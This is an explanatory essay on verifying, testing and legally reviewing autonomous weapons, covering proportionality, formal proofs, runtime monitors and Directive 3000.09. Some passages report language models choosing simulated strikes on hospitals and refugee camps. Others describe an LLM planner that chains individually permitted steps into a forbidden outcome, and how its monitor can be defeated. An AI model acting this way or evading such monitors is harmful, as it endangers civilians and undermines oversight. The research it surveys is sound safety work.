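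Combining the answers does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how they are combined. The officers' median for the headquarters was 50 deaths, but their mean was 11,448. A single answer of one million would account for most of that mean. A designer who used the mean instead of the median would set the limit more than 200 times higher.

Courts have not supplied the labels either. Cohen wrote in 2019 that no international criminal court had convicted anyone solely because harm to civilians was excessive, and that in the few convictions for disproportionate attacks the defendants had also neglected precautions. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the experiment's researchers, said that "nobody can actually say" what the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths should be.

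Evaluators can still measure how a system behaves without grading it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three language models, now long superseded, in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises. Each strike they could choose had a simulated number of civilian casualties. The average was 17.6 for Gemini 2.5 and 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1, and across all the models it rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late. Drinkall does not score these figures against correct answers, because such decisions rarely have only one. The figures show that the choice of model affects how many civilian casualties a military would be accepting, but not which model is right or whether the later strikes had become more justified as the fighting grew worse.

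A test can also check whether verdicts change in the right direction. Experts disagree about numbers but agree that more deaths make an attack harder to justify and that more military advantage makes it easier. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, found that their judgements about targeted killings responded to the relevant facts. So if adding a bystander alone makes a system approve an attack it had rejected, the system is faulty, whatever the proper limit may be. This check would have exposed the mistake in Zurek and colleagues' printed formula, which rejects some attacks because their military advantage is too great. It would not expose a system that ranked every attack correctly but set its limit far too high.

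### Whether lives and military gains share a scale

Nobody can name the coefficient, perhaps because none exists. The Swiss politician Damien Cottier (2023) takes this view in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a committee report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Its draft resolution states that proportionality judgements rest on values and interpretations of the situation "rather than on numbers or technical indicators". The resolution concludes that these judgements require human judgement, and that people must therefore keep at least a minimum of control.

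Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. A standard argument for incommensurability uses small improvements. Suppose a conscientious commander cannot say whether destroying a radar would be better or worse than sparing three civilians beside it. If the two options were equal in value, a slight improvement to one, such as a radar that would take the enemy an hour longer to replace, should make that option better, but it seems unlikely to settle the matter. The options therefore don't appear to be equal, although neither is better, and a single score for each could not represent that.

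Each expert may have had a definite exchange rate that differed from everyone else's, so the experiment does not prove that the values are incommensurable. Even if they were, some comparisons would still be possible. For example, killing a thousand people to destroy one lorry would be wrong.

Winter (2018) takes the opposite view in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, arguing that proportionality is fundamentally utilitarian because it requires the gain from an attack to outweigh the harm. Programmers could therefore build on Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century scheme for weighing pleasures against pains. Winter admits this would be very difficult, but sees a chance for states to write algorithms stricter than current law. His proposal makes most sense when both sides of the comparison consist of lives, as when destroying a rocket launcher saves a town. Kremnitzer also recommends converting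 military advantage into lives saved wherever possible. Often this isn't possible, because some gains, such as capturing a hill, save no lives.

A more modest reply is that designers need to specify only the clear cases. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that experts can reliably recognise harm that is very small or very large compared with the military value, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have meant to ban only the blatant cases. A machine built on this idea would classify expected harm as acceptable, excessive or unclear, and would hold fire or ask a person when it was unclear. For the headquarters, using the middle half of the officers' answers as an illustration, it could treat fewer than 30 expected deaths as acceptable, more than 200 as excessive, and anything in between as unclear.

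This avoids inventing a precise coefficient, but it has drawbacks. By Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's own account, most attacks fall between the extremes, so the machine would often be of no use. They also warn that holding back in every doubtful case can leave a country's own civilians exposed, and would perhaps require such restraint only of states whose survival is not at stake. Experts can also agree and be wrong. A quarter of the officers who named a number put the limit at 30 or lower, and those who named a number did not include anyone who thought that no civilian deaths were acceptable.

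The machine would also have to allow for errors in its other inputs. An attack with 25 expected deaths falls below the lower limit of 30, but if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, as with the crowded block of flats, the attack might kill 75 people, a number the officers disagree about. An attack would be a clear case only if it stayed within the limit for every plausible estimate of the deaths and of the value of the headquarters, whose staff may have moved elsewhere the night before.

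## What can be proved before deployment

Engineers can prove before deployment what a machine will do with its estimates of harm and military value, even if those estimates are badly wrong. Whether its force is necessary also depends on how it makes those estimates and which options it considers, and these are much harder to prove anything about.

### Two ways to prove a small rule

One rule might forbid a guard robot from using force that it estimates to be unnecessary. In a very simple model, the robot's controller is either watching, preparing to fire or firing, and its estimate is either "necessary" or "unnecessary". The estimate can change at any moment, for example if the intruder drops his knife. The rule forbids one of the six possible states, firing while the estimate is "unnecessary".

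In model checking, a computer starts from the system's initial state and follows every possible step until it has visited every state the system can reach. Suppose the controller checks the estimate only when it begins preparing to fire. The computer will find a path to the forbidden state: the intruder raises a knife, the controller prepares to fire, the intruder drops the knife, the estimate changes, and the robot fires anyway. The engineers then make the controller check the estimate again in the same step as it fires. The computer now reaches five states, none of them forbidden, which proves that the model obeys the rule.

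A model used to verify a robot is a simplification, so the robot's real software may contain a fault that the model lacks. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an alternative, program model checking, which examines every possible run of the actual code. This works only if the computer can determine all those runs.

Checking every state is impractical when the estimate consists of numbers, because there are too many possible values. Theorem proving instead derives the rule from a description of the system in logical steps that a computer can check. Suppose the controller scores each option by subtracting the weighted harm it inflicts from the harm it averts, and picks an option with the highest score. An option passes Lazar's pairwise test of necessity if no less harmful option scores higher. No option scores higher than the chosen one, so the chosen option passes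 regardless of how many options there are or what harms are estimated for them. This proof covers infinitely many cases, but it doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate and would hold even if they were random.

### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used model checking to show that a program controlling an uncrewed aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". A belief is an entry in the program's data, such as a record that the brakes have failed, and it may be false.

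*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype program that normally uses plans its programmers wrote. When those fail or run out, it gets more from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ranked ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". The program picks the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If plans tie, it compares how many concerns they violate.

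In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, and the uncrewed aircraft turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then outputs three options, which are a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. The program selects the left turn, which breaks only the turn-right rule. When that also fails, it selects the return to base.

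The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved for each of four concerns that whenever the selected plan violates that concern, the program believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. Each proof took under half a minute and covered 54 states of the model.

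The guarantee applies only to the plans on the list. The prototype had no general planner. The researchers wrote stand-ins for each scenario, so people chose both the plans and their ethical labels. If a label is missing, the program may fly towards people even though all four statements remain true.

The scenarios were also civilian, and several features of the design would cause trouble in a machine that uses force:

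- The program records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how badly. A plan that might graze one person therefore counts the same as one that might hit ten, whereas necessity requires comparing amounts of harm.
- It crosses off any plan it has already tried for the same goal. A guard robot built this way would shout one warning and then consider only its other options, even if a second warning would have worked.
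- It treats the programmers' own plans as ethical by default. If a guard robot's normal plans included firing at armed intruders, it might never compare that with closing the bolt.

### Proofs about the wrong rules

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish between proving that a program follows its ethical theory and proving that it does the right thing in particular scenarios. Their example of a smart home that would not evacuate illustrates why both are needed.

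An automated home has to respond to a fire at night. It can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. Its designers programmed it to follow the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. They gave the lights a value of −1, for the electricity they use, and people's safety a value of 10. People can leave only if they can see, so switching on the lights is a means to their escape. Because the program counts the lights as a bad effect, it rules out the evacuation.

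The program could have been proved to follow the doctrine. The researchers found the fault only when they considered whether the home would always evacuate people in a fire, by day or night. Even then, the system's builders could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

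In another example, the prototype aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left, turn right or continue straight on. A higher rank means a worse violation, but the paper's text and its printed code give the ranks in opposite orders.

| Route | What it might hit or damage | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Itself; runway lights | 1; 2 | 4; 3 |
| Right | Itself; an airport worker | 1; 3 | 4; 2 |
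| Straight on | An aircraft with people aboard | 4 | 1 |

The program turns left with the ranks in the text, but with those in the code it would drive straight into the other aircraft. The ranks in the code are probably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the program chose to turn left, and their proofs concern the scenario with the intruder. But a proof that the program always picks the best plan *according to its ranks* would succeed with either list. Working through one case is an easy way to detect the reversed list, as it is for the faulty proportionality formula.

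A model checker can run such cases under many conditions at once. In a low-fuel scenario, the researchers checked every combination of possible landing sites to confirm that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field. The makers of a guard robot could similarly check that it never fires at someone lying face down, whatever the other sensor readings. This method finds faults only in situations that somebody has described.

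### What the machine should have known

Lazar judges necessity by what a reasonable agent would conclude from the defender's evidence, so a proof about what a system chooses given its beliefs seems well suited to his account. Suppose a guard robot shoots an intruder whose pistol turns out to be a toy. If the robot had good evidence that the pistol was real, the shot may still have been necessary in Lazar's sense. His standard doesn't require proof that the robot will never be deceived, which nobody could provide in advance.

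However, the standard also applies to steps before the choice. A robot gathers evidence, forms an estimate from it and then acts on the estimate. The proofs described so far begin with the estimate, so they would hold equally for a robot that examined the intruder with two cameras for three seconds and one that relied on a single dark frame.

A robot may even satisfy the rule more easily by gathering less evidence. If it treats the bolt as broken without checking, the comparison no longer includes closing the door, and more force counts as necessary on the robot's evidence. A reasonable guard would have tried the bolt. The law also requires an effort to find out. The ICRC holds that attackers must do everything feasible to get timely information, up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it.

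Designers can prove that a robot gathers specified evidence before it uses force. For example, they could require that it never fires unless two cameras have had the person in view for a full second and the bolt has reported its position within the last tenth of a second. A model checker can verify this as easily as any other rule about the program's behaviour. But people have to decide whether two cameras and one second are enough, and that depends on the situation. One second may be far too short to judge a man standing still at a fence, and too long when someone with an axe is already at the watchman's door.

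### Learned components and checks during operation

In many robots, the estimate comes from a neural network trained on examples. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pistol, so there is no full specification against which to prove the network correct. Engineers can sometimes prove something narrower, for example that slight changes in brightness will not alter the label on one particular photograph, but that proof does not cover other photographs, such as one of a torch.

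Dennis and Fisher think that current methods may be unable to formally verify ethical behaviour learned purely from data. A common response is to keep the learned part away from the final decision. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's executive decisions to components that follow explicit symbolic rules, so that engineers can verify them. Zurek and colleagues divide their targeting model in a similar way. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still takes this approach, using a model checker before operation to examine the same decision-making code that the robot will run. Other researchers are extending the range of rules they can verify. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith combine verification with a logic of obligation and permission, allow for changing surroundings and several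 machines, and apply their method to an uncrewed aircraft.

Dividing a system this way makes a proof possible, but the network's output enters the proof as an assumption.

Another approach is to check each action during operation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated military planner built on a language model. The monitor tests each proposed step on a copy of its model of the world and allows the real step only if the result breaks no rule.

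In a medical evacuation case studied by Kekatos and colleagues, an aircraft flying under the protective medical emblem may carry nothing outside its medical function. The planner requests the emblem, plans a route across the front line, edits a note in the cargo list to mention ammunition, and then orders the crossing. None of these steps breaks a rule by itself, so a filter that examined them separately would allow all four. The monitor keeps a record of the earlier steps and stops the crossing. In the simulations, a planner that had no information about the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. Kekatos and colleagues also found that the protection fails if someone can forge the evidence the monitor relies on, or if the monitor doesn't cover all the tools the planner can use.

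The rules may also change during operation. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforced ethical rules on a care robot with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real machine. Their rules take the form "if this, then that, unless something else", and operators can add or remove them while the robot is working. This is convenient in a rehabilitation centre, but in a weapon it would let a commander delete the words "unless the person is surrendering", and an earlier proof would no longer apply to the changed system. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values over time could recheck itself against standard scenarios. A weapon's makers could similarly require every rule change to pass such a check before it takes effect.

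Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof. If the proof assumes that the bolt closes within a second, the robot can time the bolt every night and report when it takes longer. Designers must also decide what the machine does when an assumption fails. A loitering munition can usually abandon its attack without putting anyone in greater danger. But if a guard robot holds fire, the watchman may be killed, so holding fire is not always the safe response.

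### Options missing from the list

Calling an act necessary makes a claim about every less harmful alternative, so adding an alternative to the list can make the claim false but can never make it true. For instance, lethal fire by the guard robot was necessary until the robot's makers added a barrier. A true claim that an act is unnecessary stays true however many alternatives are added, because one better alternative is enough to establish it.

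If a robot never fires when a listed option would do better, and its estimates are accurate, it will be right whenever it holds fire because of a better option. It may still be wrong to fire, because the list may leave out a better option. Listing an option that doesn't exist causes the opposite mistake. A robot that counts on a bolt that is jammed may withhold force that the watchman needs.

Designers could try to make the list complete by including every sequence of commands the robot can carry out. With four possible commands and one command a second, there are 1,024 sequences lasting five seconds and more than a million lasting ten. A program can generate them all and prove that none is missing, but it also has to predict what each sequence would achieve. For example, the robot might be able to stop the intruder by parking in the doorway. The commands for driving there would be on the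 list, but if the designers' model doesn't represent the robot's body as an obstacle, the program will rate that option as useless. Once the list is complete, the remaining problem is whether the model is accurate.

Designers can sometimes limit how much a missing option could matter. No option can inflict less than zero harm or avert more than the whole threat, so no option can score higher than the size of the threat. Suppose the threat is 10 units. If the robot picks the disabling projectile, which scored 8.25, a missing option could score at most 1.75 higher. If it picks lethal fire, which scored 5, a missing option could score up to 5 higher. A designer who cannot list every option should therefore be most suspicious when the check favours the most harmful ones. This reasoning still depends on having the right numbers for the listed options.

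A commander may also have options that the machine does not. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition against a radar beside a busy crossroads. The munition's makers have proved that it picks the available approach angle and fuse setting that harm civilians least. But the commander also had a jammer that could have blinded the radar for the same period without hurting anyone. The attack may be unlawful even though the proof is correct, because the ICRC counts precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The comparison can also change after the munition is certified, for example if the state buys jammers a year later, even though the munition's code stays the same.

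The ICRC also thinks the duty of precaution may sometimes require choosing an autonomous weapon that people can stop quickly instead of one that they cannot. A munition with an excellent proof could therefore be the wrong choice if its operators cannot recall it and the army has another that they can. Only the commander can make this comparison, because neither munition's program includes the other among its options.

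### The undecidability argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no machine can always act morally, even when the right choice exists and nothing relevant is hidden. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written new software for a railway switch. She says she has reformed and hands over the code. A robot must release her if the software will never send a train towards workers on the track, and keep her in custody otherwise.

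The argument has five premises:

1. One of the two choices is clearly right. The robot should release her if the software is safe and hold her if it isn't.
2. The robot has all the relevant information, because it can read the code.
3. Nothing depends on chance or on anyone's free will. The code fully determines what the switch will do for any input.
4. The robot makes its decision by running an algorithm, as every known digital computer does.
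5. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether some input will make it carry out a particular instruction, such as the one that sends a train towards the workers.

It follows that any robot will sometimes release a dangerous engineer, detain an innocent one or never reach a decision.

The fifth premise rests on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, A, could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a second program, B, that takes any program's code and uses A to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If A's answer is yes, B runs for ever, and if it is no, B stops. When B is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what A predicts. This makes A wrong about B, so no program can always determine whether a program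 will stop.

Englert and colleagues show that a robot cannot always tell whether the engineer's software is safe, even if she promises that it always finishes quickly. Her software could take an input of some length, run another program for that number of steps, and send the train towards the workers only if the other program has stopped by then. It always finishes, but some input makes it dangerous if and only if the other program would eventually stop. A robot that could always tell whether her software was safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

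They also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code, and must use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious. The same reasoning applies to verifying a weapon, since no general method can determine from the code of every possible weapon whether it would ever fire unnecessarily.

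### Why designers can avoid it

The mathematics is sound, but the fifth premise is about *every* program. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the very short one for the six-state controller. An authority that certifies weapons can require a proof from the manufacturer and reject any weapon that comes without one, so it doesn't have to judge whatever code it receives. This would exclude some safe programs because nobody can prove them safe, but the authority would never have to approve a program without proof that it meets its specification.

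In the railway story, the operator could likewise tell the engineer to rewrite her software in a form that somebody can check. The story excludes this option because the robot can only release or detain her. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. They would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons, but they also essentially answer their own argument by recommending that manufacturers be required to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software satisfies the specification.

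The result does apply to machines that must judge code they did not choose, like the drones in the military version. Even for these machines, evidence-relative necessity is a less demanding standard than the one in the argument, because it requires only the judgement a reasonable agent would make. If no algorithm can determine whether a vehicle's software is malicious, a reasonable agent might be unable to determine it either. Englert and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a human could do better than the robot.

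For a weapon's controller, the number of states is a more practical obstacle than undecidability. A device with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so a model checker would eventually finish. But a single kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8192 patterns, far more than any computer could visit one by one. Engineers therefore keep the decision-making part small, or use theorem proving to cover many states at once.

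AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce long computer-checked proofs. A weapon's makers could therefore verify it again every time somebody adds an option or changes a rule. The harder tasks are now writing the right specification and building an accurate model of the world. An AI system might prove overnight that a guard robot never fires when bolting the door would protect the watchman well enough. People would still have to decide how much risk to the watchman is acceptable and find out how fast an intruder can cover the last few metres to the door.

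## Testing and legal review before deployment

Engineers can measure how fast an intruder covers those last metres by timing people as they run. They can also test the whole robot, including the neural network whose output a proof has to take as given, by staging intrusions with an actor and recording whether the robot responds as it should. A long run of trials without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, and engineers can easily calculate how rare.

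### How many clean trials are enough

If the robot fails in a fraction *p* of intrusions, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the values of *p* that they can rule out with 95 percent confidence, meaning the values that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives, for small *p*,

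p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the failure rate is therefore below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and after 3,000 it is below about one in a thousand. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show that.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 staged intrusions take 500 hours. If the robot fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If the engineers change the software in response, the earlier trials tested different software, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

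A failure rate of one in a thousand may still be too high. Over 200 uses, the chance of at least one failure at that rate is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the failure rate would have to be about one in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 trials without a failure to establish.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one use. A loitering munition might compare 500 vehicles with its target profile in one flight. If it wrongly matches one vehicle in a thousand, the chance of at least one wrong match per flight is about 39 percent. A manufacturer who quotes a failure rate per decision and a commander who thinks in flights could easily misunderstand each other.

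### When the field differs from the test

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the testers run 50 intrusions a night for 60 nights, and the robot's performance depends almost entirely on that night's fog and moonlight. They have 3,000 results but only about 60 independent ones, which support a limit of 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Failures in use can be linked too. If 200 munitions run the same software over the same town, the chance that at least one fails may be lower than 18 percent, but one unforeseen sight could make them all fail.

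The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If a person surrenders in one trial out of every hundred, the weapon encounters only 30 surrenders in 3,000 trials, so a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent in those cases. The weapon might still shoot 9 percent of people who surrender. If the enemy army is collapsing and one person in five is trying to surrender, such a weapon will fail in 1.8 percent of encounters, which is 18 times the 0.1 percent rate the testers thought they had excluded.

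An enemy can deliberately change the conditions in which a weapon operates. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which enemy troops put tyres on their tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. Every tank then has a feature that never appeared in testing, and the weapon's failure rate against tanks may rise from almost zero to almost 100 percent. More dangerously, the enemy can make civilian lorries resemble missile launchers to provoke an atrocity. Testers can have a team play the enemy and invent such tricks, but the 3/n limit then applies only to the tricks the team thought of, in the proportions in which it used them.

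Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a military environment, even without enemy interference. They mention that terrain and population differ and that civilians may be present only some of the time. A simulator has the same limitation, because its programmers must choose which people and objects to include.

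Finally, someone has to decide which trials the robot failed. Necessity is hard to judge after a real shooting because nobody knows whether the intruder would have fled at the sound of a siren. In a staged trial the testers do know, because they wrote the script. If they told the actor to run away when the siren sounds, a robot that fires without sounding it first has failed. This makes necessity easier to judge in testing than in the study of past attacks, though the result is only as realistic as the script.

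Experts disagree about how many deaths are too many, so testers cannot script a right answer on excessive harm. They can count failures only in cases that nearly everyone would judge alike. Grading errors also weaken the result. If graders miss half of all failures, a record of no failures in n trials supports an upper limit of only 6/n on the failure rate.

### Testing language models on targeting

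Drinkall's crisis simulations with language models show how these problems arise in practice. Drinkall ran 90 crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and divided each model's crises equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each crisis lasted 14 turns and involved six unnamed countries, all run by the same model. On each turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets such as an air base, five on "dual-use" targets such as a power station, which can serve both civilians and armed forces, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

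This design avoids much of the dispute over labels. It counts a strike on a hospital as a clear breach of the rule against attacking civilians, and counts strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful, separately.

| Model | Crises with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per crisis | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
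| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The samples were small. Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 were the only two models with a statistically significant difference in the number of strikes on civilian targets. The region made no detectable difference to that number, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they attacked dual-use targets.

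The results also show that the thousands of choices each model made were not independent trials. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian-target strikes per crisis, or 27 in 30 crises, and all of them fell in just five crises. If the strikes had been independent, about 18 crises would have contained at least one. Perhaps one country's attack on a city provoked others to do the same. It is safer to count each crisis as one trial, which gives 30 trials per model. Even a model that never attacked a civilian target in those 30 would have shown only that it does so in fewer than about 10 percent of crises of this kind.

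Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The simulated casualties for each type of target were averages from three historical attacks, and no human officers played the same crises for comparison. The models were also planning for whole countries, which is a different task from controlling a munition. Still, this kind of test can catch failures that a simpler one would miss. Mavi and colleagues had given models openly unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused, but a model that refuses a direct order to bomb a hospital might still choose to bomb one after ten turns of escalation.

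Armed forces use models that the study did not cover. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude within the Maven targeting system to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Results for GPT-4o do not reliably predict how a later model from another company would behave. The large differences between models tested in the same year suggest that armed forces should repeat the whole test whenever they change models.

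### What Article 36 requires

Test results protect people only if someone with the power to keep a weapon out of use has to consider them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives that duty to states that have joined the Protocol. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies even if a state buys the weapon from abroad, so the state cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

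The ICRC regards legal review as critical for every state, whether or not it has joined the Protocol, because a state needs it to be sure that its forces can fight lawfully. Assaad and Dorsey go further, saying the duty is arguably customary law, which would bind non-members such as the United States and Israel.

According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use". They do not have to consider every possible misuse. A rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it, because that is not its normal use. Reviewers can also say little about where and at whom soldiers will fire a rifle, because soldiers will judge that when they aim. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need to know much more about the expected use, including the types of target, the surroundings and how long the weapon will stay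 active. A munition that homes in on radar signals may be lawful over open sea, where only warships carry the radars it looks for, and unlawful near a port where civilian ships carry similar ones. Reviewers can approve it for the first use and forbid the second.

Reviewers cannot fully assess necessity and proportionality before deployment, because the alternatives and the military advantage differ from one attack to the next. They can check whether the weapon could satisfy these rules in the expected conditions, and whether its controls and documentation give a commander enough information to judge each attack. The ICRC infers that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because reviewers cannot assess the lawfulness of behavior they cannot anticipate.

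A state must review a weapon again after a modification that changes how it works or what effects it has. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC applies this to any change in how the system selects or attacks targets, including a change that results from machine learning. Training the software to recognise another type of vehicle, for example, would require a new review.

On this reading, a weapon that kept learning during a mission might need a new review before it fired again. Lundgren and Wood (2026) think in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems able to alter their own programs in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing needed to make fielding them permissible. Designers can avoid this problem by letting a system learn only before deployment or between missions, and keeping its software unchanged while it is armed.

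### How an approved weapon can be used unlawfully

Approving a type of weapon does not make every attack with it lawful. For example, an army could launch the radar-seeking munition at a radar on the roof of a crowded school. Even if the munition worked exactly as the reviewers expected, the attack could be unlawful because it would kill too many children for too little military gain.

According to Assaad and Dorsey, even Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They attribute the problem mainly to how the army used the systems, which produced so many targets so fast that it became harder to comply with the law. Lavender and Gospel support human decisions and do not fire weapons. But a reviewer could miss a similar problem with an autonomous weapon and approve it after examining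 only single launches, when the army meant to launch hundreds in an hour.

A system's use can also drift from what the reviewers approved, which Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". Their example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting system after its operators experimented with it. An error that wastes an analyst's time in the first use may contribute to someone's death in the second. A rule requiring a new review only when the code changes could therefore miss a change in use that matters just as much.

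### The American rules

The main US rules on testing and approval are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will perform. The weapon must function as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. It must also be robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

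The reference to adversaries covers tricks such as the tyres on the tanks, as far as testers can foresee them. The policy statement gives no number for "sufficient confidence", but elsewhere the directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before the military fields it. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The exemptions mostly cover weapons whose failures are easiest to define. For example, an operator-supervised weapon needs no senior approval if it defends a staffed base or a crewed ship by attacking incoming objects such as missiles. The same applies to a supervised weapon that defends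 an uncrewed vehicle, if it targets only objects. A patrol robot that could shoot a person to protect itself would need approval. The directive does not apply to mines.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This list covers more than software, so the rule could catch much intention creep if officials treat a new use of unchanged software as a modification.

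Much of the directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which is only part of what necessity and proportionality require. A strike on exactly the intended target can still be unnecessary if a jammer would have achieved the same aim without hurting anyone. The Department of Defense leaves it to the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to judge whether a strike is necessary. They must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

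Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a loophole that lets officials waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The procedure therefore produced no decisions in its first seven years by which to judge how strict it was, although this doesn't prove that anyone evaded the rule, since every system up to then may have qualified for an exemption. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

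Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last.

The directive may also have changed since the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest in March 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them, which would bring such software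 under the same tests and approvals.

The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in June as part of the annual defence bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the rules emphasise human judgement and responsibility but largely endorse the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Whether testing can keep pace

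In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Trials and simulations give only a partial picture of how such systems fail. When a system's workings are opaque, engineers may be unable to trace a failure to its cause. Data from one war may also be wrong for another. Withdrawing a faulty system after it has been used is not enough, because the attackers have already used a weapon whose effects they could not foresee.

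The briefing covers software that advises people, and it expressly excludes autonomous weapons. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to those weapons, because no officer is there to catch a wrong output before the strike.

There is plenty of evidence of pressure to move quickly. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers of military AI have often sidelined or cut short the engineering checks that are normal for conventional weapons. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to address an acquisition system that has fallen behind technological change. In November he issued a memo aimed at reforming the lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently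 unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Neither announcement shows that anyone skipped tests for a particular weapon. Faster approval is also less worrying for a gun that shoots at drones than for a munition that searches for and attacks vehicles in a town. Human Rights Watch objects that armed forces use AI before anyone can test it reliably and independently to a "universally established standard". This requirement is demanding, because if states have not agreed on such a standard, no system can meet it, however thoroughly its makers have tested it.

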